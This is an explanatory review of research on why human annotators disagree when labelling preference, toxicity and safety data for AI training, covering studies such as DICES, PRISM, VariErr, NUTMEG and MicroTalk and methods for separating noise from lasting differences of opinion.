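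Reward models don't detect these differences well. In theory, a reward model that fits a 60–40 split scores the preferred answer only slightly higher. Zhang and colleagues tested whether close scores signal disagreement by measuring how often a model rated a strongly disputed pair as more contested than an undisputed one. Random guessing would be right half the time. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels were right 46 per cent of the time on MultiPref and 48 per cent on HelpSteer2, and training them on every annotator's vote did not help. Models that predicted a spread of scores for each answer did better, at a still modest 55 to 65 per cent.

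### How much depends on who the annotators are

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked whether people's identities and beliefs predict what they find toxic. They had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts: five that expressed prejudice against Black people, five in African American English and five that contained swearing. Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes.

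Ratings of the prejudiced posts varied strongly with people's beliefs and less with their demographics. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate these posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, which means the two measures share about a third of their variation (the square of the correlation). More conservative people also tended to rate the posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.44, or about a fifth of the variation. Women's average rating was about a third of a standard deviation higher than men's. Black participants rated the posts slightly more offensive than white participants did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them.

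These correlations don't carry over to other kinds of post. People who held racist beliefs rated the posts in African American English as slightly more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found these posts. For swearing, the best predictor was traditional values, with a correlation of 0.25. The large effects also come from ratings averaged over five hand-picked posts. Averaging reduces the influence of slips and passing moods, so single ratings would be harder to predict.

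Some of this disagreement may come from mistaken or missing information rather than conflict, even though the ratings follow people's attitudes. The scale of racist beliefs partly measures whether people deny that racial inequality exists, which is a question of fact. Someone who finds African American English offensive may also have misunderstood it. Sap and colleagues suggest recruiting annotators who speak the dialect or know that its typical words are not inherently toxic, which is a remedy for missing information.

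Later work casts doubt on some of the demographic findings, including those in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023). In that study, 262 people gave online comments 13,036 offensiveness ratings, which differed significantly by race, age and gender. For example, Hispanic annotators' ratings were about 0.4 points lower on a five-point scale than the comparison group's. The analysis allowed for some comments being more offensive than others, but not for some individuals being harsher than others. Each person gave about 50 ratings, so a few unusually lenient people can make a whole group look lenient.

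In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed the same ratings, allowing for how harshly each annotator rated in general. None of the demographic characteristics then had a clear effect of its own, and the same was true in a larger hate speech dataset with 1,385 annotators. Some effects depended on the text. For example, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators'. The researchers' method shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so the results do not show that group differences are absent. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets.

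Other researchers have measured how well group membership predicts an individual's ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) reports that predictions improved by 10 per cent with demographic information, by 10 per cent with survey answers, and by 22 per cent with both. It also cites an earlier model whose average error fell from 0.81 points with demographic features to 0.61 when the rater's identity was added. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, found that demographics generally added little, except in a survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly informative. A person's earlier ratings were the best predictor. A short description of the person's values, written by a language model from those ratings, kept more than 70 per cent of the useful information.

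One of their datasets was DICES, a collection of safety ratings that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) describe in *DICES Dataset*. In its most detailed part, 123 Americans of varied age, gender and ethnicity all judged the same 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. Sorensen and colleagues found that sorting DICES raters into just two groups by their inferred values kept 60 per cent of the useful information about them, whereas demographics added almost nothing. The difference between the two groups may partly reflect how readily people call something unsafe, as well as deeper values.

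Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet fully separate sincere differences from noise. They discarded 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. But a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe would be hard to tell apart from one who hadn't read the conversations.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider population. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They chose their own topics, often controversial ones, and rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect". Identity had some influence on what people talked about. Of the links tested between identity and topic, 11 per cent were statistically significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Older people, for example, talked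 more about elections and travel. But most topics attracted a mixture of people. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants used almost the same words to ask whether God exists. Even when participants asked the same thing, their ratings differed.

Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each quality at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided over whether it should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and widely spread answers. No model suited everyone. In the American sample, when the most popular model appeared alongside three others chosen at random, people picked it only about 45 per cent of the time, while chance would give 25 per cent. Length, formatting and refusals explained just 6 per cent of the variation in scores. The remaining variation does not necessarily reflect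 values, because the models also differed in quality and, as Kirk and colleagues note, rating on a fine scale adds noise.

Demographic groups are thus a poor substitute for individuals. A developer who recruits equal numbers of men and women, or of people from each continent, will capture some of the variation in what people want but may miss most of it. Individual ratings are also imperfect, because the same person often answers differently on another day.

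### How the designer's purpose changes the reading

All of these studies asked people for their own judgment, but a developer can instead tell annotators to apply one view set out in written guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A researcher studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

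Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts. One group answered whether they personally felt that each post was hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. Another group applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The last group was given a short definition of hate speech and asked whether each post met the criteria, and reached only 0.15.

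The posts were the same in each case, so the instructions determined how much people disagreed. The instructions also changed what a disagreement meant. Two people who report different personal feelings can both be right, but if they apply the same guidelines and reach different answers, at least one has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. A developer who sets a rule first can therefore treat disagreement as uncertainty about the right answer, even on a subject as contested as hate speech. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept their instructions light, but a rule that swatting always counts as forceful would have settled the dispute in their task too.

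The reading therefore depends partly on the developer's purpose, but the purpose alone doesn't settle it. The group with the short definition knew they were supposed to apply criteria, and they still disagreed as much as the people who gave their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues also point out that no guidelines cover every case, so annotators have to fill the gaps with their own judgment. According to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), projects usually keep no record of which guideline an annotator applied to each item. Without that record, a developer can't tell whether two annotators who disagree understood the same rule differently or relied on different rules.

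A rule also moves the conflict to an earlier stage, when someone decides what the guidelines say. High agreement among labelers does not show that the guidelines are good. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers classifying television violence who pursued agreement so hard that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series with plenty of fighting. The coders applied the scheme consistently, but few viewers would have accepted the result.

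A rater's false belief remains false whatever the developer's purpose in collecting the labels. One of the DICES questions was whether a conversation contained misinformation. A rater who believes a debunked theory may sincerely answer "no" about a conversation that repeats it, and the label then accurately records a mistaken belief. Under descriptive annotation, every sincere answer is valid as a report of what the rater thinks, which is all that a survey of opinion needs, but the answers are not all equally good evidence about the world.

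DICES also shows that whose judgment to use can depend on what the labels are for. It compared the raters' majority verdict on each of the 350 conversations with that of in-house safety experts, who write guidelines for raters as part of their job. The two differed in 34 per cent of cases, and in most of these the experts called the conversation unsafe while the majority called it safe. If the company wants to enforce its own policy, the experts are the better authority and the majority missed many violations. But the experts are too few and too unusual to represent the public, if the company wants to know what the public finds unsafe.

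The same applies to the 100 annotators who compared two replies to a nervous speaker. Suppose the developer now tells them to prefer the reply that gives practical advice in the fewest words. Anyone who still chose the warm reply would be misapplying the rule, though they could be right that they would rather receive it.

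## Can error be told apart from lasting difference in the data?

### Why one answer per person is not enough

Suppose again that annotators choose between a warm reply, A, and a blunt one, B, and that 60 per cent choose A. Two different populations could produce this result. In one, everybody is unsure and picks A with probability 0.6. In the other, 60 per cent would pick A every time and 40 per cent B every time. If each person answers only once, the developer can't tell the two populations apart from the totals, however many people answer.

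Asking everyone a second time separates the two populations. An unsure person switches by picking A and then B, or B and then A, and the probability of this is

(0.6 × 0.4) + (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.48.

About 48 per cent of the unsure population would therefore switch. In the population with fixed opinions, nobody would.

Most real populations will lie somewhere in between, with people leaning towards one reply to different degrees. Let q be the probability that a particular person picks A. That person switches with probability 2q(1 − q). If m is the average of q across the population and v is its variance, a measure of how widely people differ, then

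share who switch = 2m(1 − m) − 2v.

The share of votes for A gives m, so the developer can work out v from how often people switch. Two answers per person therefore show how much people differ, but not what kinds of people there are. The two populations in this table look the same after two answers.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of people | Half pick A 80% of the time, half pick it 40% of the time | Four fifths pick A 70% of the time, one fifth pick it 20% of the time |
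| Votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Switch between two answers | 40% | 40% |
| Pick A exactly twice in three answers | 33.6% | 37.2% |
| Lean towards A | 50% | 80% |

The populations are politically quite different, since one is evenly divided and the other has a large majority for A. A third answer from each person reveals a difference, but it is so small that the developer would need roughly a thousand annotators to detect it reliably. In general, a developer can recover a mixture of n types only if each person answers the question at least 2n − 1 times, because the mixture has that many unknowns, namely each type's probability of picking A and the size of every type but one. The answers must also be independent, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it.

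Comparisons between different replies raise a similar problem. Suppose half of one population ranks three replies A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every two-way comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. If each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data will distinguish these populations from each other, or from one in which everybody answers by tossing a coin. Yet B is a natural compromise in the first population, because nobody ranks it last, and A is a natural compromise in the second for the same reason.

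A developer who asked each person to rank all three replies would see the difference. Two comparisons from the same person, A against B and B against C, would also be enough in this case. If people also make mistakes, the developer needs more answers from each person.

Ghafouri and colleagues note that in the more widely used preference datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

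### Correcting for people who contradict themselves

Some older datasets include repeated questions, usually to check whether workers were paying attention. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used these repeats to separate stable opinions from noise. They define a person's primary label as the one they would give most often if they could label an item repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers.

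The first step is to estimate p, the chance that a label is not the person's primary one. Someone contradicts themselves when exactly one of two answers is a departure from their primary label. If the share of people who do so is r, then r = 2p(1 − p), and therefore

p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.

For a question with two possible labels, the second step is to correct the observed share a of people who chose A:

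share whose primary label is A = (a − p) / (1 − 2p).

If 60 per cent of votes are for A and 48 per cent of people switch, p is 0.4 and the corrected share is 100 per cent, which means that everybody leans towards A and the votes for B were all noise. If nobody switches, p is 0 and the corrected share stays at 60 per cent.

The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to depart from their primary label on a given item. As a result, it gives 72 per cent for both populations in the table above, although the correct figures are 50 and 80 per cent. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the correction may fail to reduce noise when this likelihood varies between people, and say that collecting many repeated answers from each annotator would allow weaker assumptions.

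Gordon and colleagues' largest dataset contained 1.8 million online comments that annotators had marked as toxic or not. It included about 100,000 repeated labels, but few people had labelled any particular comment twice, so the researchers grouped comments by how much people disagreed about them. Where the split was about 60 to 40, people contradicted themselves 29 per cent of the time. The formula adjusts that split to about 65 to 35, so most of the disagreement remains.

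They then considered an ideal program that always gives the majority's label and so scores perfectly in the usual test, which compares its labels with the majority's. The table shows how it scores against individual annotators, first using all their labels and then using only their estimated primary labels. The score for toxicity is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a program that ranks every toxic comment above every harmless one and 0.5 for guessing. The other scores are accuracies.

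| Task | All labels | Estimated primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of news articles | 49% | 63% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Meanings of words in sentences | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Everyday objects in images | 90.1% | 91.1% |

A real toxicity classifier of the period scored 0.97 in the usual test but 0.73 in the corrected one. Classifiers have improved greatly since 2021, but when people hold lasting opposed views about a comment, even a better classifier that has to make one decision for all of them will make one that some think is wrong.

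The size of the correction is less certain. The credibility dataset had no repeated labels, so Gordon and colleagues predicted each person's labels from those of similar annotators and treated the prediction errors as departures from primary labels. This method can count a lone dissenter's settled opinion as noise. On the adult content task, where they could compare the two methods, the estimated rate of departures was 5 per cent from repeated answers and 23 per cent from predictions.

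They also tested the correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same comment at least three times. Using only one label from each case, the correction closed about 27 per cent of the gap between the ideal program's measured accuracy and the value based on the person's most common answer.

Someone who switches answers may also find either one acceptable. Gordon and colleagues give the example of a fact checker who judges an article differently on a second reading because another part of it caught their attention. A program that gives the fact checker's less common answer gets no credit, even if the fact checker would have accepted it.

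### Whether annotators have preferences at all

Gordon and colleagues assume that each person has a primary label to find. Ghafouri and colleagues question that assumption and argue that developers should check whether answers express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four types of response:

- A **non-attitude** has no opinion behind it.
- A **constructed preference** is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever catches their attention. It contains some information, but may change with the wording or the occasion.
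- A **measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the process, such as a misread reply or a confusing scale. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.
- A **genuine preference** reflects a person's values or tastes, although the person may not yet have fully settled on it.

To measure how often people rate inconsistently, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They used the PRISM conversations and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 per cent) were inconsistent. They also report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56 per cent of their own pairs in PRISM and 37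 per cent in PluriHarms.

These figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. In about half of the 136 PRISM pairs, the prompts were the same but the chatbot's replies were not, so the replies may have deserved different scores. In the paper's appendix, the rate across about 44,000 PRISM pairs is 55 per cent, which may be too high for the same reason. In four of the seven PluriHarms pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other. For example, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about pupils, which a careful person could well rate as more harmful.

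The evidence is better where the content was identical. Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM pairs with the same prompt, reply and model, which left 44 cases. The scores within these pairs differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average difference of 35. The researchers sorted the cases by reading them.

| Type of response | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A correct answer about whether one can bury a geocache | 89 and 15 |
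| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 91 and 50 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

The researchers call the preference constructed because the neutral answer about Kanye West could seem balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. They classified a response as a non-attitude if they could not think of a plausible preference that would explain the scores. They put all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges in that category, but none of the cases about values or matters of opinion.

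That pattern is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ghafouri and colleagues used the content to help decide the category. They judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they classed inconsistent scores for greetings as non-attitudes. The 44 cases also can't show how common non-attitudes are overall, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They acknowledge both problems and add that a non-attitude and a very unstable preference can produce identical scores.

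PluriHarms included seven pairs of prompts, three of which made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 17 per cent of cases, a person's harm scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one request was more harmful, but people rated the less harmful one higher by over 15 points in 8 per cent of cases.

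Rewording a question about finding security flaws in an app hardly changed the average score, which was 48 for one version and 49 for the other. Although 22 per cent of individuals moved by more than 30 points, their changes largely cancelled out. The averages for the two reactor prompts were 80 and 65, so the change of wording pushed people in one direction. A larger sample would not remove such an effect, though many people may have seen a real difference between those two requests.

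### When filtering out inconsistent people changes the verdict

The best-known result from Ghafouri and colleagues is that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. It may sound as though they removed people who had answered the same question differently, but the filter used another measure. They sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

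inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random.

A value well below 1 means that a person rates prompts on the same theme similarly, while a value near 1 means that the theme makes no difference to how varied their ratings are. Most people averaged below 1. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew panels of five annotators from the more consistent half, the less consistent half and the whole group, and compared their majority verdicts. In the appendix, they report that 17 prompts changed verdict when they used only the more consistent half, and 11 when they used only the less consistent half. They do not explain how these counts relate to the 18.6 per cent.

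Careful judgment can look like inconsistency on this measure. Someone who thinks one request about privacy is harmless and another is outrageous has high variance within the theme, even if they would give the same scores a month later. Someone who rates every request about privacy at 80 looks very consistent but may not be reading closely.

The 13-point gap in harm ratings between the more and less consistent halves also depends on this measure. If some of the less consistent, more lenient people were making finer distinctions, the filter would remove one side of a real disagreement about how cautious a chatbot should be. The 18.6 per cent figure is therefore evidence that the choice of annotators matters a good deal, but not that the excluded answers were meaningless. The researchers also found no simple way to screen for inconsistency beforehand, because age, politics, education and other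 traits explained little or none of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a more elaborate statistical model could account for all these kinds of noise. They answer that the four types of response need different remedies, so a model that treats them as different amounts of the same noise loses information the developer needs. Their answer is persuasive for a misread reply or a badly worded question, where the developer has to change the task.

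Another objection is that inattention causes most inconsistencies. The reply is that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and vary with the wording and type of content. Inattention therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it may still explain some of them, because someone can pass a check and still skim a greeting.

A third objection is that current methods work well enough because errors average out in large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors do not average out, which is correct, but they did not train a model to measure how much harm the errors do. They say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting answers would improve a reward model. They also accept that nobody knows how common these problems are across the field. Human preferences may become less central, they acknowledge, as developers find other ways to train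 models, but they expect these preferences to remain important for safety, personalisation and evaluation.

Having people rate some items twice need not cost much. One proposal is to repeat 5 to 8 per cent of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In the proposal's example, five people each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents per rating, so repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

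### Asking people how sure they are

An easier method is to ask people how confident they are in their ratings. In *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, Alaçam, Hoeken and colleagues (2025) used a dataset in which 43 people read 90 German statements about women, rated how hateful each one was, and then rated how certain they were. They sorted the ratings by confidence and by distance from the average of everyone else's ratings. A rating far from the average suggests a real difference of opinion if the person was confident in it, but could be a guess if they were unsure.

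| | Close to the others' average | Far from the others' average |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | 1,137 ratings | 881 ratings |
| Lower confidence | 775 ratings | 570 ratings |

If disagreement came mainly from uncertainty, unsure people should stray from the average more often, but about 44 per cent of the more confident ratings were far from the average, compared with 42 per cent of the less confident ones. The pattern varied between statements. When people rated whether it was hateful to say that the gender pay gap is not a problem of sexism, those who departed from the average were often unsure of their rating. Ratings of "Equality is a human rights issue" varied even though people were confident.

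Alaçam and colleagues adjusted each person's confidence ratings to that person's own average, so "higher confidence" means more certain than usual for that person. This keeps naturally confident people from making up most of the top row, but someone who was sure of every answer, and only slightly surer of some, would appear in both rows. The ratings also report only how certain people feel, and people can feel certain of something false.

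### Asking people to explain and review their answers

Annotators can also check their own work. For the VariErr dataset, four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a reason for each answer. Two months later, they reviewed all the answers and reasons without knowing who had written them. An answer was probably a mistake if the person who gave it now rejected it, and more likely to reflect a lasting difference if that person stood by it while others rejected it.

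Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) analysed these reviews in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* and estimated, using a statistical model, that a typical annotator rejected about 7 per cent of their own earlier answers. The odds of an answer departing from the consensus were about nine times as high for ambiguous items, but annotators were less likely to reject their own answers to those items. People therefore tended to stand by their readings of ambiguous sentences even when others read them differently. The ninefold figure should be treated with some caution because the researchers identified ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves.

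They also propose a test of whether a dataset has one shared truth or several individual ones. It models the chance that a judge accepts a labeller's answer to an item:

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + labeller effect + judge effect + item effect + pair effect.

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of acceptance to the chance of rejection. The pair effect accounts for a particular judge accepting a particular labeller's answers unusually often or rarely. Chew and colleagues estimate how much each effect varies and compare the variances.

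If the item variance is much larger than the others, some items are hard for everyone and people otherwise judge alike, so it is reasonable to assume a single shared truth. If the labeller and pair variances are much larger than the item variance, the disagreement depends on who is answering and who is judging, which suggests that people have stable individual interpretations.

The overall acceptance rate in VariErr was about 91 per cent. The last column of this table shows what that rate would be if one effect were a standard deviation less favourable than average.

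| Effect | What a large variance would suggest | Variance in VariErr | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Some items are hard for everyone | 0.94 | 78% |
| Labeller | Some people's answers are generally less acceptable | 0.02 | 89% |
| Judge | Some people are stricter than others | 1.16 | 76% |
| Pair | Some people share a way of interpreting sentences | 0.23 | 86% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better. But their results don't match the pattern they consider ideal for that conclusion, because the labeller and pair variances are well below the item variance. Their case depends mainly on the judge variance. A strict judge may demand better reasons from everyone without interpreting the sentences differently. With only four judges, one unusually strict or lenient person could also account for much of the variance.

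The pair variance is more relevant to shared interpretations, but it is small, and the 16 pairs include each person judging their own answers. People may well find their own reasoning more convincing than other people's, which would produce some pair variance even if no two annotators thought alike. VariErr seems to contain both hard items and lasting personal differences, and the test does not clearly support either account. The test is useful because it lets a developer compare these sources of disagreement numerically, though the results would mean more in a dataset with dozens of judges.

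### Looking for groups that disagree

When people answer each question only once, a developer may still be able to use what is known about them. If older annotators consistently label certain comments differently from younger ones, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, built a statistical model on this idea. Dawid and Skene had assumed one true label for each item, whereas NUTMEG allows one for each group. It assumes that labels arise in four steps:

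1. Each group has its own correct label for each item. Before seeing any data, the model treats all labels as equally likely.
2. Each annotator has a competence score, which is the probability that they answer an item in earnest. Chance decides whether they do so on a particular item.
3. An annotator who answers in earnest gives their group's correct label.
4. An annotator who does not answer in earnest picks a label at random, according to personal habits such as nearly always choosing "toxic".

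The computer then works backwards from the labels to estimate each group's correct answers and each annotator's competence.

Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They created 150 annotators, four fifths in a majority group and one fifth in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the two groups disagreed and how often annotators answered carelessly. As the groups disagreed more, conventional methods that estimate one right answer per item became steadily worse at recovering the minority's answers. NUTMEG recovered most of them with little loss of accuracy for the majority. It also estimated annotators' competence better, with a correlation of 0.81 with the true scores, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that assumes one right answer.

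Estimating a small group's answers takes a lot of data. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on a fifth of the items. When the minority made up 30 per cent of annotators, NUTMEG needed five labels per item to get 92 per cent of the minority's answers right. Using the majority's correct answers for the minority would be right 80 per cent of the time. When the minority made up 10 per cent, NUTMEG needed more than 15 labels per item to reach the same 92 per cent accuracy. The main reason is that with five randomly chosen annotators, about 59 per cent of items have no labels from a group that small, and the model has to estimate the group's answers from other items. Ivey and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of just collecting more labels.

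These simulations suit the model, because the groups were the source of disagreement and everyone in a group had the same opinion. Results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues used Pei and Jurgens's politeness and offensiveness ratings, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education. They trained language models on labels from NUTMEG and measured how closely the predictions matched the spread of labels from new annotators in each group. NUTMEG did better than majority voting, the one-truth model and training on every individual label for politeness, but the differences between methods were not significant for offensiveness.

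Ivey and colleagues suspect that the offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically between these groups. This fits the reanalysis of the same ratings by Maurer and colleagues, who found no clear effect of any demographic trait on its own. People disagreed about what was offensive, but the demographic categories did not capture who disagreed with whom.

This is a serious limitation, because NUTMEG has to attribute any remaining disagreement within a group to carelessness. Suppose 60% of men and 60% of women prefer warm replies from a chatbot, and the rest prefer blunt ones. If a developer grouped annotators by gender, the model would tend to treat the people who prefer blunt replies as incompetent, again mistaking a minority's values for noise within each group.

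Ivey and colleagues suggest that developers could instead group people by how they answer, but they did not test this. It would help with the people who prefer blunt replies. But people who share a misunderstanding also answer alike, so the model could group them too and treat their mistake as a correct label.

### Stable differences that are not about values

Repeated questions have the same weakness, because people can be consistently wrong. An annotator who believes a false claim will keep favouring the chatbot answer that repeats it, and one who has misunderstood the instructions will keep misapplying them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid answer, and recommend interviewing annotators about how they interpret the task. Repeated questions are most useful for finding noise, since a person who answers at random will eventually contradict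 themselves.

Even a stable difference that involves no mistake may have little to do with values. In *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a program could recognise the four VariErr annotators from their labels and written reasons. They gave the program numerical representations of the text, after removing some of the content of the sentences being judged. It identified the right person 57 per cent of the time from a single answer and 96 per cent from the average of 50 answers by the same person, compared with 25 per cent by guessing.

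The four annotators clearly had lasting habits. One chose "neutral" most often and another chose "contradiction" most often. They also differed in the length of their explanations and their use of words like "might", and writing style alone was enough to identify the right person about half the time. None of this suggests that the four wanted different things from an AI system, and for most of these sentences it is hard to see what preference they could have had.

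Chew and colleagues list other reasons why certain annotators might consistently agree with each other. These annotators may use the same shortcut, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. They may have learned from the same training examples. Or they may be specialists who know something the other annotators don't, in which case the disagreement would last only until the others learned it. Chew and colleagues therefore describe their test as evidence, but not proof, of lasting differences in interpretation.

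A developer can sometimes tell error from lasting difference by checking stable answers against a known truth. If two groups consistently disagree about whether a chatbot's arithmetic is correct, a calculator will show which group is wrong. No such check exists for how much comfort a chatbot should offer, but the developer can still ask people for their reasons. Someone who prefers the blunt reply may dislike being soothed, which is a matter of preference. But if they prefer it because they think a late practice run makes nervous speakers worse, their choice rests on a factual claim, and they might choose differently if they learned that it was false.

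## Does disagreement shrink when people share reasons and evidence?

A developer can also let people who disagree exchange reasons. If one side comes to accept the other's answer because of those reasons, the original disagreement probably came from uncertainty. If both sides understand each other and still disagree, a conflict of values is more likely. Neither outcome is conclusive, because people also give in or hold out for bad reasons.

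### Letting annotators call a case irresolvable

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, tested this question with 316 crowd workers on two tasks. In the sarcasm task, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers chose reviews that had split earlier annotators three to two. In the relation task, workers used official definitions to decide whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place.

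Workers first labelled ten texts alone. Software then put them into groups of three, with exactly one dissenter for each disputed text. The groups argued in a written chat under pseudonyms, in two rounds an hour apart. Each worker then privately chose one of the two labels or a third option, "irresolvable". Without that option, a group could seem to agree when some members had merely given up. The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. Some groups lost a member and continued with one person on each side. In total, 308 groups remained in the analysis.

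After the discussion, workers also said what they thought had caused the disagreement. Three of these causes were associated with significantly lower odds of resolving it. The last column compares a group in which everyone named the cause with one in which nobody did.

| Cause | What workers meant by it | Odds of resolution multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective case | The answer depends heavily on personal taste | 0.12 |
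| Contradictory evidence | The text contains signs pointing both ways | 0.23 |
| Fuzzy definition | People define sarcasm, or the relation, differently | 0.23 |

Contradictory evidence made agreement much less likely, presumably because nobody in the group knew anything that would settle the matter. Such cases involve uncertainty, so a failed discussion is weak evidence of a conflict of values. The figures may also exaggerate the effect of subjectivity, because workers named the causes of disagreement after the discussion, and those who had failed to agree may have decided that the case must be a matter of taste.

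The researchers expected disagreements about sarcasm to be harder to resolve, and workers did disagree about it more at the start. But once the analysis controlled for the causes workers reported, sarcasm cases were slightly more likely to be resolved, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is less surprising given that workers blamed fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence more often in the sarcasm task, so the analysis had already accounted for much of what made it difficult. The question of whether a review is sarcastic also has a right answer, because the reviewer either meant to be sarcastic or did not.

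Schaekermann and colleagues had official answers for 25 of the relation sentences. They compared the discussion groups with 24 workers who simply reconsidered their labels and 26 who saw how others had voted but could not talk to them. Only discussion made the labels significantly more accurate. But the comparison groups were small, and the researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the scores, which may have removed some of the hardest judgments.

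When two workers disagreed with a third, the group settled on the majority's original answer only about half the time, so majorities didn't seem to win automatically. But the other half includes disagreements that were never resolved, so this doesn't show that lone dissenters won as often as majorities. Groups in which everyone wrote a similar amount were less likely to agree, and when they did agree, they were less likely to be right. Perhaps when one member wrote more than the others, it was often because they knew the answer and were explaining it.

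### Arguments about questions with a known answer

*MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) used a simpler form of argument on the same kind of sentence. Workers gave an answer, wrote a justification, read a counterargument from an earlier worker and could then change their answer. One sentence mentioned "Bush and his secretary of state", and workers had to decide whether it implied that Bush had lived in the United States. The rules allowed them to assume that national officials had lived in the country they served. One worker argued correctly that a man with a secretary of state must be the president. Another wrote only "He was president", which relied on outside knowledge.

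Workers who only answered were right 59 per cent of the time. Those who also wrote a justification were right 66 per cent of the time, and those who went through all these steps 71 per cent, so more than half of the gain came before workers saw any counterargument. The full system, which also selected workers for the quality of their explanations, reached 84 per cent. For the same money, a majority vote reached 58 per cent and a Dawid-Skene-type algorithm 64 per cent. Drapeau and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard sentences. One person with a good argument can help when most people make the same mistake, whereas extra votes do not.

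Bad arguments also change people's minds. In an early prototype, almost as many workers switched from correct answers to wrong ones after reading bad arguments as switched from wrong answers to correct ones after reading good arguments. Workers changed their answers 46 per cent of the time when the researchers wrote the counterarguments, compared with 20 per cent when other workers wrote them, but the changes were no more likely to be corrections. Someone who changes their mind after reading a polished argument may have learned something, or may only have been swayed by the quality of the writing.

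In a live conversation, people can question an argument before they accept it. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2019) had workers who disagreed chat in pairs and later matched them with new partners, so that a correct minority could gradually spread its answer. Accuracy on the relation task rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 points for MicroTalk's single counterargument. They also tested a word puzzle in which the answer had to be related to a positive clue and unrelated to the negative ones. If the positive clues are "suit" and "tie" and the negative ones are "corporation" and "speed", "card" is a better answer than "business", which is related to "corporation", or "knot", which is related to "speed". Discussion raised the accuracy of 12 workers from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent.

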